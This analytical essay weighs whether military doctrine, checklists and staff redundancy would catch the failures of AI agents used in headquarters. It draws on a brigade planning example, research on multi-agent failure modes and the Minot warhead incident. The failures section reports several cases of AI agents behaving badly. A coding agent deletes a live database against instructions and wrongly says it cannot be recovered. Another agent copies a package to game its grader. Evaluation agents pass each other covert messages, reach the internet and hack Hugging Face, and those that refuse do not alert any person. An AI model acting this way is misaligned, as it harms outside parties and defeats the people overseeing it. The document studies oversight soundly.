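# Whether military doctrine, checklists and staff redundancy offset the failures seen in civilian AI agents

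## How a military staff checks its work, and the two arguments about agents

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools, with limited human direction at each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office work. Some agents have invented facts or acted outside their instructions, and in some cases nobody noticed for days or weeks. Armed forces are now giving agents work in their headquarters, where a mistake can end up in an order to troops. People disagree about how much protection military habits offer. One argument is that drills, written procedures, second checkers and formal authority would catch what civilian firms missed. The opposing argument is that those practices depend on people doing the routine work, and weaken when agents do it.

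### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot answers a question, and a person decides what to do with the answer. In November 2026 the news site MeriTalk described one such chatbot, the US Army's Staff Sgt. Star. A recruiter asks it which waiver an applicant needs, it finds the answer in approved guidance, and the recruiter does the paperwork. An agent with the same job might look up the applicant's file, fill in the waiver, send it to the right office and return to it if the office refused it.

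*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agentic system into parts. The language model interprets the situation and picks the next action. Developers add a memory, a set of tools (databases, sensors, other programs) and a control loop called the orchestrator, which calls the model again after each action and can hand parts of the task to further copies of the model, called subagents. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, with no sharp line between an elaborate chatbot and a simple agent.

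An agent uses the output of each step as the input to the next, so an early mistake can affect every later step. It also chooses many of its sources as it works, so a reviewer who reads only the final document may have no way of knowing what it consulted or left out.

### One order through a brigade staff

A military staff is the officers and soldiers who gather information, plan and write orders for a commander. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, and its staff has sections for intelligence, operations, logistics, fire support, engineering and other fields, each led by a section chief. The documents the staff writes, such as estimates, briefings and orders, are called staff products.

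US Army staffs use the military decision-making process (MDMP) to turn a mission from higher headquarters into an order. The seven steps are receipt of mission; mission analysis; course of action development, analysis, comparison and approval; and production of the order. A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook for staffs, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, also has a chapter on rehearsals, which come after the order.

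Suppose a division orders a brigade to defend a ridge on the far side of a river. A logistics planner takes the weight limit of the only bridge from an outdated map and writes that the brigade's fuel trucks can cross, when they are actually too heavy.

At receipt of mission, the staff reads the division's order and picks out the tasks, limits and deadlines. It then sends the battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. The Army's one-third/two-thirds rule reserves two-thirds of the planning time for subordinate units. So the battalions study the ground while the brigade is still planning, and one of them may send a scout to the bridge.

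During mission analysis, each staff section keeps a running estimate, which is an up-to-date assessment of its own field. Suppose a logistics planner's estimate relies on a bridge with a certain weight limit. The logistics chief reads the estimate before it leaves the section and may ask where the limit came from. Meanwhile, the engineers write their own estimate from a reconnaissance report, and it gives a lower limit. Both figures reach the mission analysis briefing, where the sections present their findings to the commander. An engineer who hears the logistics officer count on the bridge can object immediately.

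If nobody objects, the planners return to the bridge when they develop courses of action, because they have to draw a supply route on the map. It comes up again in course of action analysis, or war-gaming, when the staff plays through each plan event by event against an officer acting as the enemy. Sections also hold synchronization meetings to line up their timings. Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how their executive officer brought prepared questions to such a meeting, including what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early. A similar question about when fuel reaches the ridge would probably reveal the problem with the bridge.

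The staff next compares the options, and the commander chooses one. The commander is the approval authority, which means an order needs the commander's formal consent before it takes effect. By this point the commander mostly sees summaries, though one who has driven over the bridge may still catch the mistake. The person who then assembles the written order has the logistics and engineer annexes side by side and can see that their weight limits differ. The last step is the rehearsal, where subordinate commanders walk through the plan, often on a model of the terrain. The officer whose trucks must cross the river states the time and route in front of the engineers.

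Only a few of these occasions are inspections. The logistics chief reviews the estimate to find faults, and the commander can refuse the plan. Most of the others who might catch the wrong figure would notice it because they need the bridge for their own work.

### Where US forces use agents

The main point of access is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal to commercial language models that opened in December 2025 and is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined on August 31, 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, more than 2 million people had used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Users can also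 build agents there. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool for building them, reports more than half a million custom agents. The figure doesn't show how many of these carry out several steps on their own.

A GenAI Task Force goes to units and builds agents with them. Its lead, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, said at a conference in November that an agent his team built at Fort Campbell had cut a cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. According to a Pentagon post described in IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* (2026), the task force built more than 20 agents for sailors in Hawaii in July and helped automate operational reporting and briefing preparation, which are both ordinary staff work.

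Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is closer to combat. According to the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The release adds that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk also lists operational planning among the system's uses. The network builds on work behind the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a Maven user can pick a target that the software has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike without leaving the interface.

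The newest large step is in network defence, where Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). Oversight may be lagging. A defence intelligence official told Washington Technology that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February.

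### The argument that military practice offsets the failures

The case for offsetting has four premises.

- A1. The civilian failures got through because checks were missing.
- A2. Armed forces have those checks.
- A3. The checks detect the kinds of error that agents make.
- A4. The checks stay in place once agents are in use.

If all four hold, an agent would do less damage in a headquarters than in a company, because someone would stop the error first.

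A1 is a claim about causes, so supporting it requires showing that the missing check would have stopped the civilian failure, not just that some check was missing. A case in which an agent's error passed a working check counts against A1.

A2 is easy to support from written doctrine. The MDMP is part of Army doctrine, the published principles on how a force operates, and units add standard operating procedures (SOPs), their own written instructions on who does a recurring task and how. It is less certain how well units follow the process in practice. In 2023 the Army published the handbook that accompanies its *Military Decision-Making Process* to reverse "negative MDMP trends" in training exercises. The handbook compares the method to a crew-served weapon that takes time and training to master. A staff can evidently go through the seven steps and do them badly. A2 therefore has to mean that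 units carry out the checks, which is harder to show than that manuals contain them.

Some direct experience bears on A3. The captains of the 101st Airborne report that AI tools in their exercise produced wrong unit designations and invented control measures, and that section chiefs caught these errors. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) makes a more general case for treating agents like troops. He wants the military to qualify agents on real missions, place them under commanders and leave humans to own the risk. By his own account, his practical experience comes from a hobby project in his basement, so it is weak evidence for a claim about headquarters.

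A3 is harder to defend given a result that Nichols also reports. In the raw results of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Officers usually assume that a subordinate who can do the hard part of a job can also do the easy part, so they check the hard part more closely. With an agent, that habit could lead the checker to miss errors in the easy part.

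A4 concerns what happens after the first months. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, says that his command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and that so far none has strayed. Human operators currently check all of the agents' work. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Eubank also describes a continuing review of which tasks still need that check. He expects to give the agents more freedom as they prove themselves, as happens with a new soldier. The safety of doing this with agents depends on whether good performance on past tasks predicts performance on the next one, so doubts about A3 also apply to A4.

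The captains believe a unit has to secure A4 in advance. They would write limits on AI into SOPs before operations begin and appoint a validator for each class of staff product, a named person responsible for confirming that those products are correct. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these arrangements is worse off than one that does not adopt it.

### The argument that the checks weaken

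The opposing case also has four premises.

- B1. The checks work because separate people do the work.
- B2. Agents take over the steps in which those people noticed errors.
- B3. Approving a finished product is a weak substitute.
- B4. Adding checkers does not repair the loss.

The bridge example illustrates B1. The planner and the engineers used different sources and both had a reason to care about the weight limit, so the staff had a redundant check on it that nobody had arranged. Someone who rejects B1 would say that the formal reviews catch most errors and that the rest are caught by luck.

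For B2, Richard and colleagues describe a scenario resembling a brigade staff. A planning agent sends the supply question to one subagent, strike options to another and intelligence collection to a third, and the orchestrator merges their answers into courses of action. A human staff does this merging in meetings. If the supply subagent passed on the wrong weight limit, no engineer would be in the room to hear it. Richard and colleagues say that such systems change who decides, who talks to whom and who knows what, often without the organisation explicitly deciding to change them. They infer this from how agents work and have not tested it in a headquarters.

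A smaller real case comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo and has a tool that gives its commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) relays an official's statement, from a single interview, that the job used to take four to five person-hours. For B2, it matters whether people used to find mistakes during those hours. The command lost little if they spent the time copying figures onto slides. But if they compared flight records with cargo records and telephoned someone when the two disagreed, it lost a check that may never have appeared in any procedure.

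The captains' account is the best reply to B2. Their tools did the clerical work, and the staff spent the hours saved on understanding the problem and testing the plan. The staff also developed the courses of action by hand. On this view, agents can strengthen checking if people keep the steps that call for judgment and use the time saved to scrutinise the rest. The disagreement is partly about whether clerical work can be separated so neatly from judgment, since someone doing a clerical task such as copying a weight limit might also question the map.

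B3 rests largely on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than the evidence warrants. This bias causes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a commander approves the order because no warning appeared beside the bridge. It also causes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice from the automation although other information contradicts it, as when an engineer accepts the agent's figure despite having the reconnaissance report on the desk. A validator can guard against both by checking the original sources, but that takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

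B4 is a reply to the suggestion of adding more reviewers. Extra reviewers help most when their checks are independent, meaning that one reviewer's chance of missing an error does not depend on whether another missed it. Two officers who read the same polished draft may both accept the figure in it even if it is wrong. That would be a common-cause error, one that several checkers miss for the same reason, and a second agent working from the same outdated map could miss an error in the same way. GenAI.mil now offers models from more than one company, which could make agents that check each other less alike, but a different model would still be using the outdated map. One point against B4 is that the executive officer's questions for the synchronization meeting came from an AI tool, which shows that software can also add scrutiny if a staff uses it to question a plan and has people in the room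 who know enough to answer.

Someone could accept that civilian firms lacked checks and that armies have them (A1 and A2), and still believe every premise of the other argument. A4 and B2 conflict directly, because a check cannot stay in place if the people who performed it no longer do the work in which it happened. The two sides also differ over which checks count. Formal approval and named validators can remain on an organisation chart whatever the agents do, but the engineer can raise the objection at the briefing only after writing an estimate.

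## Which checks were missing when civilian agents failed

Testing A1, the premise that civilian failures got through because checks were missing, requires well-documented failures, and few firms publish the details. Three of the four cases below come from AI companies training or testing their own models. That is not typical office work, but these companies have disclosed more about what went wrong than most firms that use agents.

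### Four failures

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which he had told to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies, and then told him he could not recover the data. According to his posts at the time, he found the loss himself within about a day, and the restore function worked when he tried it.

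Replit had let the agent work directly on live data. Software firms normally give developers a separate copy to experiment on, and after the deletion Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development and live data separate. The case fits A1 well because, with that separation, the agent would have destroyed only a copy. Lemkin's instruction could not replace the separation because nothing in the software enforced it.

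A case from OpenAI's training runs fits A1 badly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent got hold of the original and copied it into its answer. Its reasoning log includes doubts about whether this was allowed, but it carried on. OpenAI did have a check, an automatic grader, but it gave the copied work a high score. Because the score fed into training, it also rewarded the agent for cheating. Staff found the case only when they went back through old logs after the July incident.

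The July incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set its agents a series of security exercises called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face's servers in search of answers. METR (2026), which sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a shared message board.

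OpenAI ran the ExploitGym evaluations without the standing instructions, safety classifiers and automatic reviewer of agents' actions that it uses for customers. It also did not monitor the agents' reasoning, although it did so for many models in training. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A1 needs that kind of evidence, but the claim is about the system in late August, after staff had studied the incident. People at OpenAI had also received warnings that did not depend on the missing monitors. The first message between agents dates from May 12. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the later response did not know what this meant. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios'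 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service they were using. The security team repaired it, which happened to wipe the messages, and the evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board.

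Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and its staff connected the two events on July 20, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 69 days after the first message. Better monitoring might have produced an earlier alert, but a person received the June 27 alert and let the run continue, and the same could have happened with another. METR's investigation mostly covers July 7 to 13, so the account of the warnings in May and June depends on what OpenAI reported.

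In one episode, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorization without establishing whether the other agent had any right to give it. Some agents refused to take part. In OpenAI's examples, they left, argued or interfered with the others, but none alerted a person.

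Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report on Anthropic's disclosure, three Claude models breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had configured wrongly, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place in April, three to four months before Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30.

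| Failure | Check that was absent | Check that was present and failed | Who noticed, and when | Nearest military check | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Separation of live data from a test copy | None, only an instruction | The customer, within about a day | Approval authority | Yes, if the software enforced it |
| OpenAI's copied package | Review of how the agent got its result | Automatic grader | OpenAI staff, in a later review of logs | Validator | Only if the validator examined the method |
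| Hugging Face attack | Monitoring of reasoning; customer safeguards | Isolation; the decision on the June 27 alert; internal reporting | Hugging Face, public after 5 days; OpenAI, after 9 | Watch officer with a list of events to report | Only if the list covered messages between agents |
| Anthropic's tests | Confirmation that the test was closed off | The isolation itself | Anthropic, public after three to four months | Safety inspection before live fire | Yes |

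The best match in the table is the inspection before live fire, in which a safety officer confirms that the range is clear and the limits are in place. A test that can accidentally reach external organisations is the same sort of hazard, and someone who had to sign off on the set-up would probably have tested the connection.

The Hugging Face case is harder to judge. A military operations centre keeps a watch officer on duty, often with a list of events that the officer must report to the commander at once. The list removes the discretion that the on-call staff used on June 27. But someone has to think of each event beforehand, and in the spring of 2026 the list might not have included messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that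 the alert is false. They must do so even if nobody understands what the agents are doing, although the monitor still has to recognise the behaviour as severe.

### Counting failures across many systems

Single incidents don't show how often checks are missing or how often they fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for systems in which several agents share a task. A trace is the full log of what the agents wrote and did on one task, and a framework is the software that gives them roles and passes their messages. Human experts read about 150 traces to identify 14 failure modes. A language model then labeled the larger set using that list, so the totals depend on the model's labels.

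The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The tasks were benchmark problems, and the models behind the agents are now well out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to the agents a headquarters would use today. The kinds of failure are more useful, and Cemri and colleagues sort them into three categories.

- *System design issues* make up 44.2% of failures. Agents repeat steps they have already finished (15.7% of all failures), don't recognise that the task is complete (12.4%) or ignore its requirements (11.8%).
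- *Inter-agent misalignment* makes up 32.3%. The most common form is an agent whose action does not match its own reasoning (13.2%). Others drift off the task or fail to ask for clarification.
- *Task verification* makes up 23.5%. Agents stop too early (6.2%), check the result incompletely or not at all (8.2%), or check it and pass it although it is wrong (9.1%).

The verification figures matter most for A1. The premise explains the failures in which a check was missing or incomplete, but not the slightly more common ones in which a check was done and gave the wrong answer.

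Cemri and colleagues also tried repairs to ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4%. A further step that compared the finished program with the original request raised it by 15.6%, so a missing check was part of the problem. But written procedure alone did not make agents reliable. Another framework, MetaGPT, had a software firm's standard operating procedures built into its agents' instructions and still failed on 60% of its tasks.

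### Marshall's argument from the MDMP

Jeep Marshall, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who works in process improvement, thinks the military solved these problems long ago and AI researchers have rediscovered what doctrine already contained. Marshall (2026), in *The Super-Intelligent Five-Year-Old*, assigns the three categories to phases of an operation: design failures before execution, misalignment during it and verification failures after it. By his figures, 68% of failures fall before or after execution. He says the MDMP guards against the early failures because planners spend 40% of their time on mission analysis. In his view, the after action review deals with the late ones, because a unit compares what it planned with what happened and decides what to change.

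Marshall's 68% is about right as the combined share of design and verification failures. He uses an earlier breakdown of 37, 31 and 31%, but the shares from the 1,642 traces give almost the same total. His mistake is to treat the categories as phases. Cemri and colleagues say that design failures occur during execution and are named for where their cause lies. For example, an agent repeats a finished step or loses track of the conversation in the middle of the work. Mission analysis would not prevent that, and human staffs rarely need a procedure against it. Mission analysis would not help when an agent ignores the task's requirements either, because those are already written down.

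The after action review also comes too late for most verification failures, in which an agent declares unfinished or faulty work complete. The nearest military practice is the section chief's review of an estimate before it leaves the section. For agents that fail to ask for clarification, the nearest is the confirmation brief, in which subordinates tell the commander how they understand a new order. Both practices address the failures in question, so part of Marshall's argument holds. The failure modes that a staff practice could plausibly catch, including ignored requirements, account for a little under half of all failures, but only about a fifth of all failures were themselves a missing check or a missing question.

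These shares would also shift in a real headquarters. Cemri and colleagues mostly studied agents that work inside one shared process, whereas a brigade might give each section its own agent, answerable to that section's chief. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep separate information and serve different people. Repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets, which account for about a fifth of the failures in the 1,642 traces, do not arise there in the form that Cemri and colleagues describe. But an act that serves one agent's user can be a failure for another's, as might happen when an agent protects its own section's fuel allocation. Withheld information and ignored input, the problems that synchronization meetings exist to solve, accounted for under 3% of failures in the shared systems. They could well be more common among agents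 that can't see each other's files.

Marshall also wants agents organised like a staff, with a coordinator above specialists. He cites a study by Google and MIT researchers that ran 180 experiments on different arrangements of agents. Errors grew to 17.2 times a single agent's level without central coordination and 4.4 times with it, which supports having a chief of staff. But on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, as it largely does in the MDMP, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%.

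Dividing work into a chain of steps does not ensure that anyone checks it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence on a forecasting question, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's answers and a correct minority view disappeared. A staff of agents could complete all seven steps of the military decision-making process (MDMP) and still make both mistakes.

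Marshall's direct evidence is a trial of his own. *Herding Cats in the AI Age* reports that one practitioner worked with agents on one collection of notes for 33 days, and that 12 of 14 predicted failure modes appeared within 72 hours. The trial supports the list of failure modes, but not Marshall's claim in *MDMP Platform Blueprint* (2026) that it proved the principles work. To show that doctrine prevents these failures, he would have to compare similar work done with and without it.

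Marshall is more cautious in *The Digital Battle Staff* (2026), where he says that military agents are subject to the same failure modes as civilian ones. By his account, military doctrine helps only if the unit applies it to the agents, and he gives an example in which nobody did. After the US raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over the reported use of Claude. Claude's exact role is not public. Marshall argues that the forces involved had planned the raid in detail but had not analysed how the AI tool fitted into it, agreed rules for its use or arranged to review its performance. If he is right, a force can have the checks that A2 describes and still not apply them to AI tools.

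### Civilian work with strict procedures

One objection to A1 is that civilian institutions also have strict checks. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have checklists, second signatures and people with the authority to stop work. Many software firms require a colleague to review each code change, and they release it to a small share of users before everyone gets it. If the agents that failed were working outside such checks, the relevant difference is how strict the procedures were, not whether the institution was military, since armies have both strict and loose procedures.

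Research on organisations gives the objection some support. Cemri and colleagues draw on work about high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few serious accidents. The researchers who developed that idea in the 1980s studied US Navy aircraft carriers, civilian air traffic control and a civilian nuclear plant, and found similar habits in all of them.

The Hugging Face incident supports it too, because the same company had both a strict and a loose arrangement. After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's own test, built around a known incident, so the reduction may not be as large elsewhere. Still, OpenAI already had the missing protections without any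 help from the military, and used them for customers but not in its research environment. The separation that Replit lacked was likewise ordinary practice in its own industry.

A defender of the military argument can answer that we should compare similar jobs. A brigade's fuel estimate is more like a business's delivery forecast than like work in a nuclear plant's control room. The business may let one analyst send out the forecast, while the brigade's estimate goes through a section chief, a briefing and a commander. That answer has some force, because armies have more procedure than most offices for routine planning. They therefore also have the most to lose there if agents bypass that procedure.

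But agents also enter a force through its less strict parts. Users of GenAI.mil can build their own, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gave its main projects, including Agent Network, six months to show a first capability. Marshall, who wants the military to adopt agents, warns that this leaves very little time for systematic testing. An agent that a planner builds on the portal to save time may get no more review than Lemkin's did, even if the order it contributes to later goes through every step of the MDMP.

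The objection also makes more evidence relevant. If how strict the procedure is matters most, hospital and airline experiments on checklists apply to a brigade staff as much as military ones do, and a military unit that skips its own reviews should be grouped with the firms in the table.

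## Procedures and checklists: what they catch, and what changes when a step is automated

Hospitals, airlines and armed forces all rely on written procedures. These range from broad principles to single checkboxes, and each kind catches different errors. We can illustrate the differences with the brigade's fuel trucks, which have to cross a river on a bridge that may not bear their weight.

### Doctrine, SOP and checklist

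The doctrine for the crossing would be to keep supplies within reach of the troops who need them and to plan supply together with the fighting. The brigade could do this by sending trucks over the bridge, building a ferry or moving a stock of fuel across early. Because doctrine allows several plans, a wrong one can look like a legitimate choice, so doctrine alone catches few errors.

An SOP assigns each task to a particular person or section. It might require the logistics section to draft a table of truck movements, the engineers to supply a weight limit for each bridge, and the logistics chief to review the table before the planners use it. If the engineers never supply a limit, anyone who knows the SOP can see what is missing and whom to ask.

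A checklist turns one of those tasks into items with a yes or no answer. Two items could be "The weight limit comes from an engineer report less than two days old" and "The heaviest loaded truck weighs less than the limit." People can read a checklist as they work, whereas a drill is for responses that leave no time to read.

### Errors that a checklist can catch

A checklist catches an error if someone foresaw that kind of failure, the item names a condition that a person can observe, and a person then looks. People often fail to look. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), describes a favourite exercise of simulator instructors, who load a crew with work and distractions until it skips the taxi checklist and takes off with the wing flaps up. The flaps are on the list and their position is easy to see, but even very good crews miss them and may not find out why the aircraft will barely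 climb until they reach the after-takeoff checklist.

A checklist can catch several common agent errors for which the right answer exists outside the agent's draft. If an agent gets a unit's name wrong, a reader can compare it with the list of units under the brigade's command. A reader can find a missing annex by checking the order's table of contents. The captains of the 101st Airborne also reported invented control measures. Control measures are lines or points on a map that troops use to coordinate, so a reader can confirm that each one in the text also appears on the map.

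The outdated bridge map is harder for a checklist to catch. The wrong figure would pass an item that only requires the plan to include a weight limit. An item that requires the figure's date and source would probably expose it, but whoever writes the checklist has to think of old maps beforehand.

A plan can pass every item on a checklist and still rest on a plausible but false assumption. Suppose an agent assumes that the enemy's artillery can't reach the bridge, which was true last week but no longer is. The draft has all its annexes and the unit names are right. If the checklist requires the plan to list its assumptions, the plan still passes, because the agent has listed this one. Only someone who knows where the artillery is now would object, and the mission analysis briefing is the place to do it.

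In aviation, a false assumption can also lead a crew to the wrong checklist. Burian, in work for NASA on emergency checklists, describes crews who see a low oil pressure warning and run the checklist for that warning. The pressure is low because the engine has stopped, so they need the checklist for a lost engine. They can complete every item correctly and still not deal with the emergency.

So checklists partly support A3, the premise that military checks detect the kinds of error agents make. They also help with the problem Nichols's example raised, that agents sometimes fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones. An officer who trusts the agent may not think to check a unit name, but a checklist reminds the officer to do so.

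### The engine-fire experiment

By around 1990, US accident investigators had cited the misuse of checklists in several airline accidents. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) warned that an apparent remedy, electronic checklists that keep track of skipped items, might solve some problems and create others. The study tested this with an engine emergency in a flight simulator.

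*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that when an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

The experiment was small. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what is probably the same simulation, with twelve crews from one major airline and three kinds of checklist. One was on paper, one was electronic and required the crew to acknowledge each item as they completed it, and one was electronic and detected and marked off completed items automatically. If four crews used each kind, the percentages represent three of four crews and one of four. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about a quarter of the time,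 so the figures are suggestive at best.

The figures also cover only cases where the automation is wrong. Suppose crews always respond correctly when the automated checklist's advice is right, and a quarter of crews using paper would get any such fire wrong. The automated checklist would then cause fewer errors overall as long as its advice was wrong in less than a third of fires. A commander could reasonably accept such a tool. But the remaining errors would occur when the tool is wrong, and on these figures crews would then be three times as likely to make the mistake as they would be with paper.

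A crew with a paper checklist has to read the instruments to work out which engine is burning before it can follow the steps. The automated advice let the crew skip that. Something similar would happen if an agent drafted an order and then filled in its checklist. The validator would see a tick beside "bridge limit confirmed" and might never open the engineers' report.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A checklist can counter the weak form by requiring the validator to write down the figure from the engineers' report, which is hard to do without reading it. It offers less protection against the strong form, in which the validator has both figures and trusts the agent's. Jovchevski and colleagues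 also cite research in which the bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis. Agents that present commanders with ready-made options are closer to systems that recommend actions.

### Six warheads at Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with twelve cruise missiles, six under each wing. Staff at Minot should have removed the nuclear warheads from all twelve before the flight, but six missiles still had theirs, and the crew didn't know.

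Maj. Gen. Douglas Raaberg's report for the Air Force, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, traces the mistake to a schedule change. The missiles hang in sets of six on a frame called a pylon. After planners chose two pylons for the flight, supervisors swapped one for another, and maintenance staff removed the warheads from the replacement. Schedulers updated a detailed task list but not the slides the squadron worked from. The following week's slides again listed the original pylon, and the error passed from there into the wing's approved schedule.

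The wrong schedule should have done no harm, because the procedures required several people to check what the missiles carried. They could either shine a flashlight through the small diamond-shaped window on each missile and read the label that identifies the payload, or look up the pylon's status. The table combines Raaberg's findings with those of the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon.

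| Required check | Who had to do it | What happened | Why the lapse seemed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label on every missile in the shelter before any other work | The weapons handling team | The pylon left after 22 minutes; the full check takes about 45 | Crews had got used to connecting the trailer to the tow vehicle while the check was still under way, to save time |
| Verify the payload before connecting the trailer | The tow drivers | Neither driver did it | Some drivers skipped it if a colleague had confirmed the first check |
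| Look up each pylon's status before permitting the move | The munitions control centre | The controller gave permission without looking | The controller's supervisor had never trained staff to do it |
| Verify every missile on both pylons before flight | The bomber's radar navigator | The navigator looked at one missile, on the safe pylon | Some of the squadron had a habit of spot checks |

The pylon that was ready for the flight had a paper sign on each side and the armed one had none, but nobody on the team acted on the difference. Crews then spent about seven hours loading the missiles onto the aircraft, according to a U.S. Air Force timeline. They spent longer with the missiles than anyone else, but Raaberg writes that the technical manuals did not require them to look at the payload. The Defense Science Board lists another payload check, by the aircraft's crew chief, which also did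 not happen.

One person, a maintenance supervisor, did catch the mistake. While the team was at the shelters, the deputy head of the handling section told her by phone which pylons were moving, and she said at once that one of them had never been through her shop. He promised to get back to her. The first schedule he opened did not list the pylon, which supported what she had said, but a colleague at the shelter told him it was the wrong schedule. Another schedule and the notes on a whiteboard matched what the colleague said, so he let the move go ahead, but both had come from the same faulty planning process. Raaberg is sure that the supervisor would have stopped the operation if he had called her back.

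Her objection is the kind B1 describes, in which people notice errors because separate people do the work. No checklist required her to raise it. She knew which pylons her shop had worked on and happened to be on the phone.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), includes an estimate that about 25 people failed in some duty, roughly ten by breaking handling procedures and the rest by contributing to the scheduling errors. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation for so many failures on the same job, and the Defense Science Board describes how the procedures had loosened over the years. Crews had once put signs on several sides of an unarmed pylon and orange cones around it, but no written directive described these markings, and at Minot they had been reduced to a sheet of paper. Each group that received a weapon used to check its serial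 number and sign for it. The Air Force had dropped this step for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some staff did not think "verify" in the checklist meant looking at the missile.

Most of those involved also believed that the missiles were harmless. The procedures made no exception for missiles believed to be unarmed, because the check was meant to establish whether they were. But a person who expects to see the same label every time soon has little reason to look, and a validator who has read a hundred correct estimates from an agent would have similarly little reason to check the next one.

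Inspections did not reveal the problem. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one in 2003, and Raaberg found no pattern in the reports that pointed to the incident. One small warning came in June 2007, when a two-person crew failed an unannounced test of the same missile check. The sergeant on that crew was on the team that moved the armed pylon two months later.

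One airman found the missing warheads because he did the check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), a crew at Barksdale came to unload the aircraft about nine hours after it landed. The airman shone his flashlight through a window, saw that the warhead was live and called his supervisor. By then the warheads had been out of the shelter for about a day and a half.

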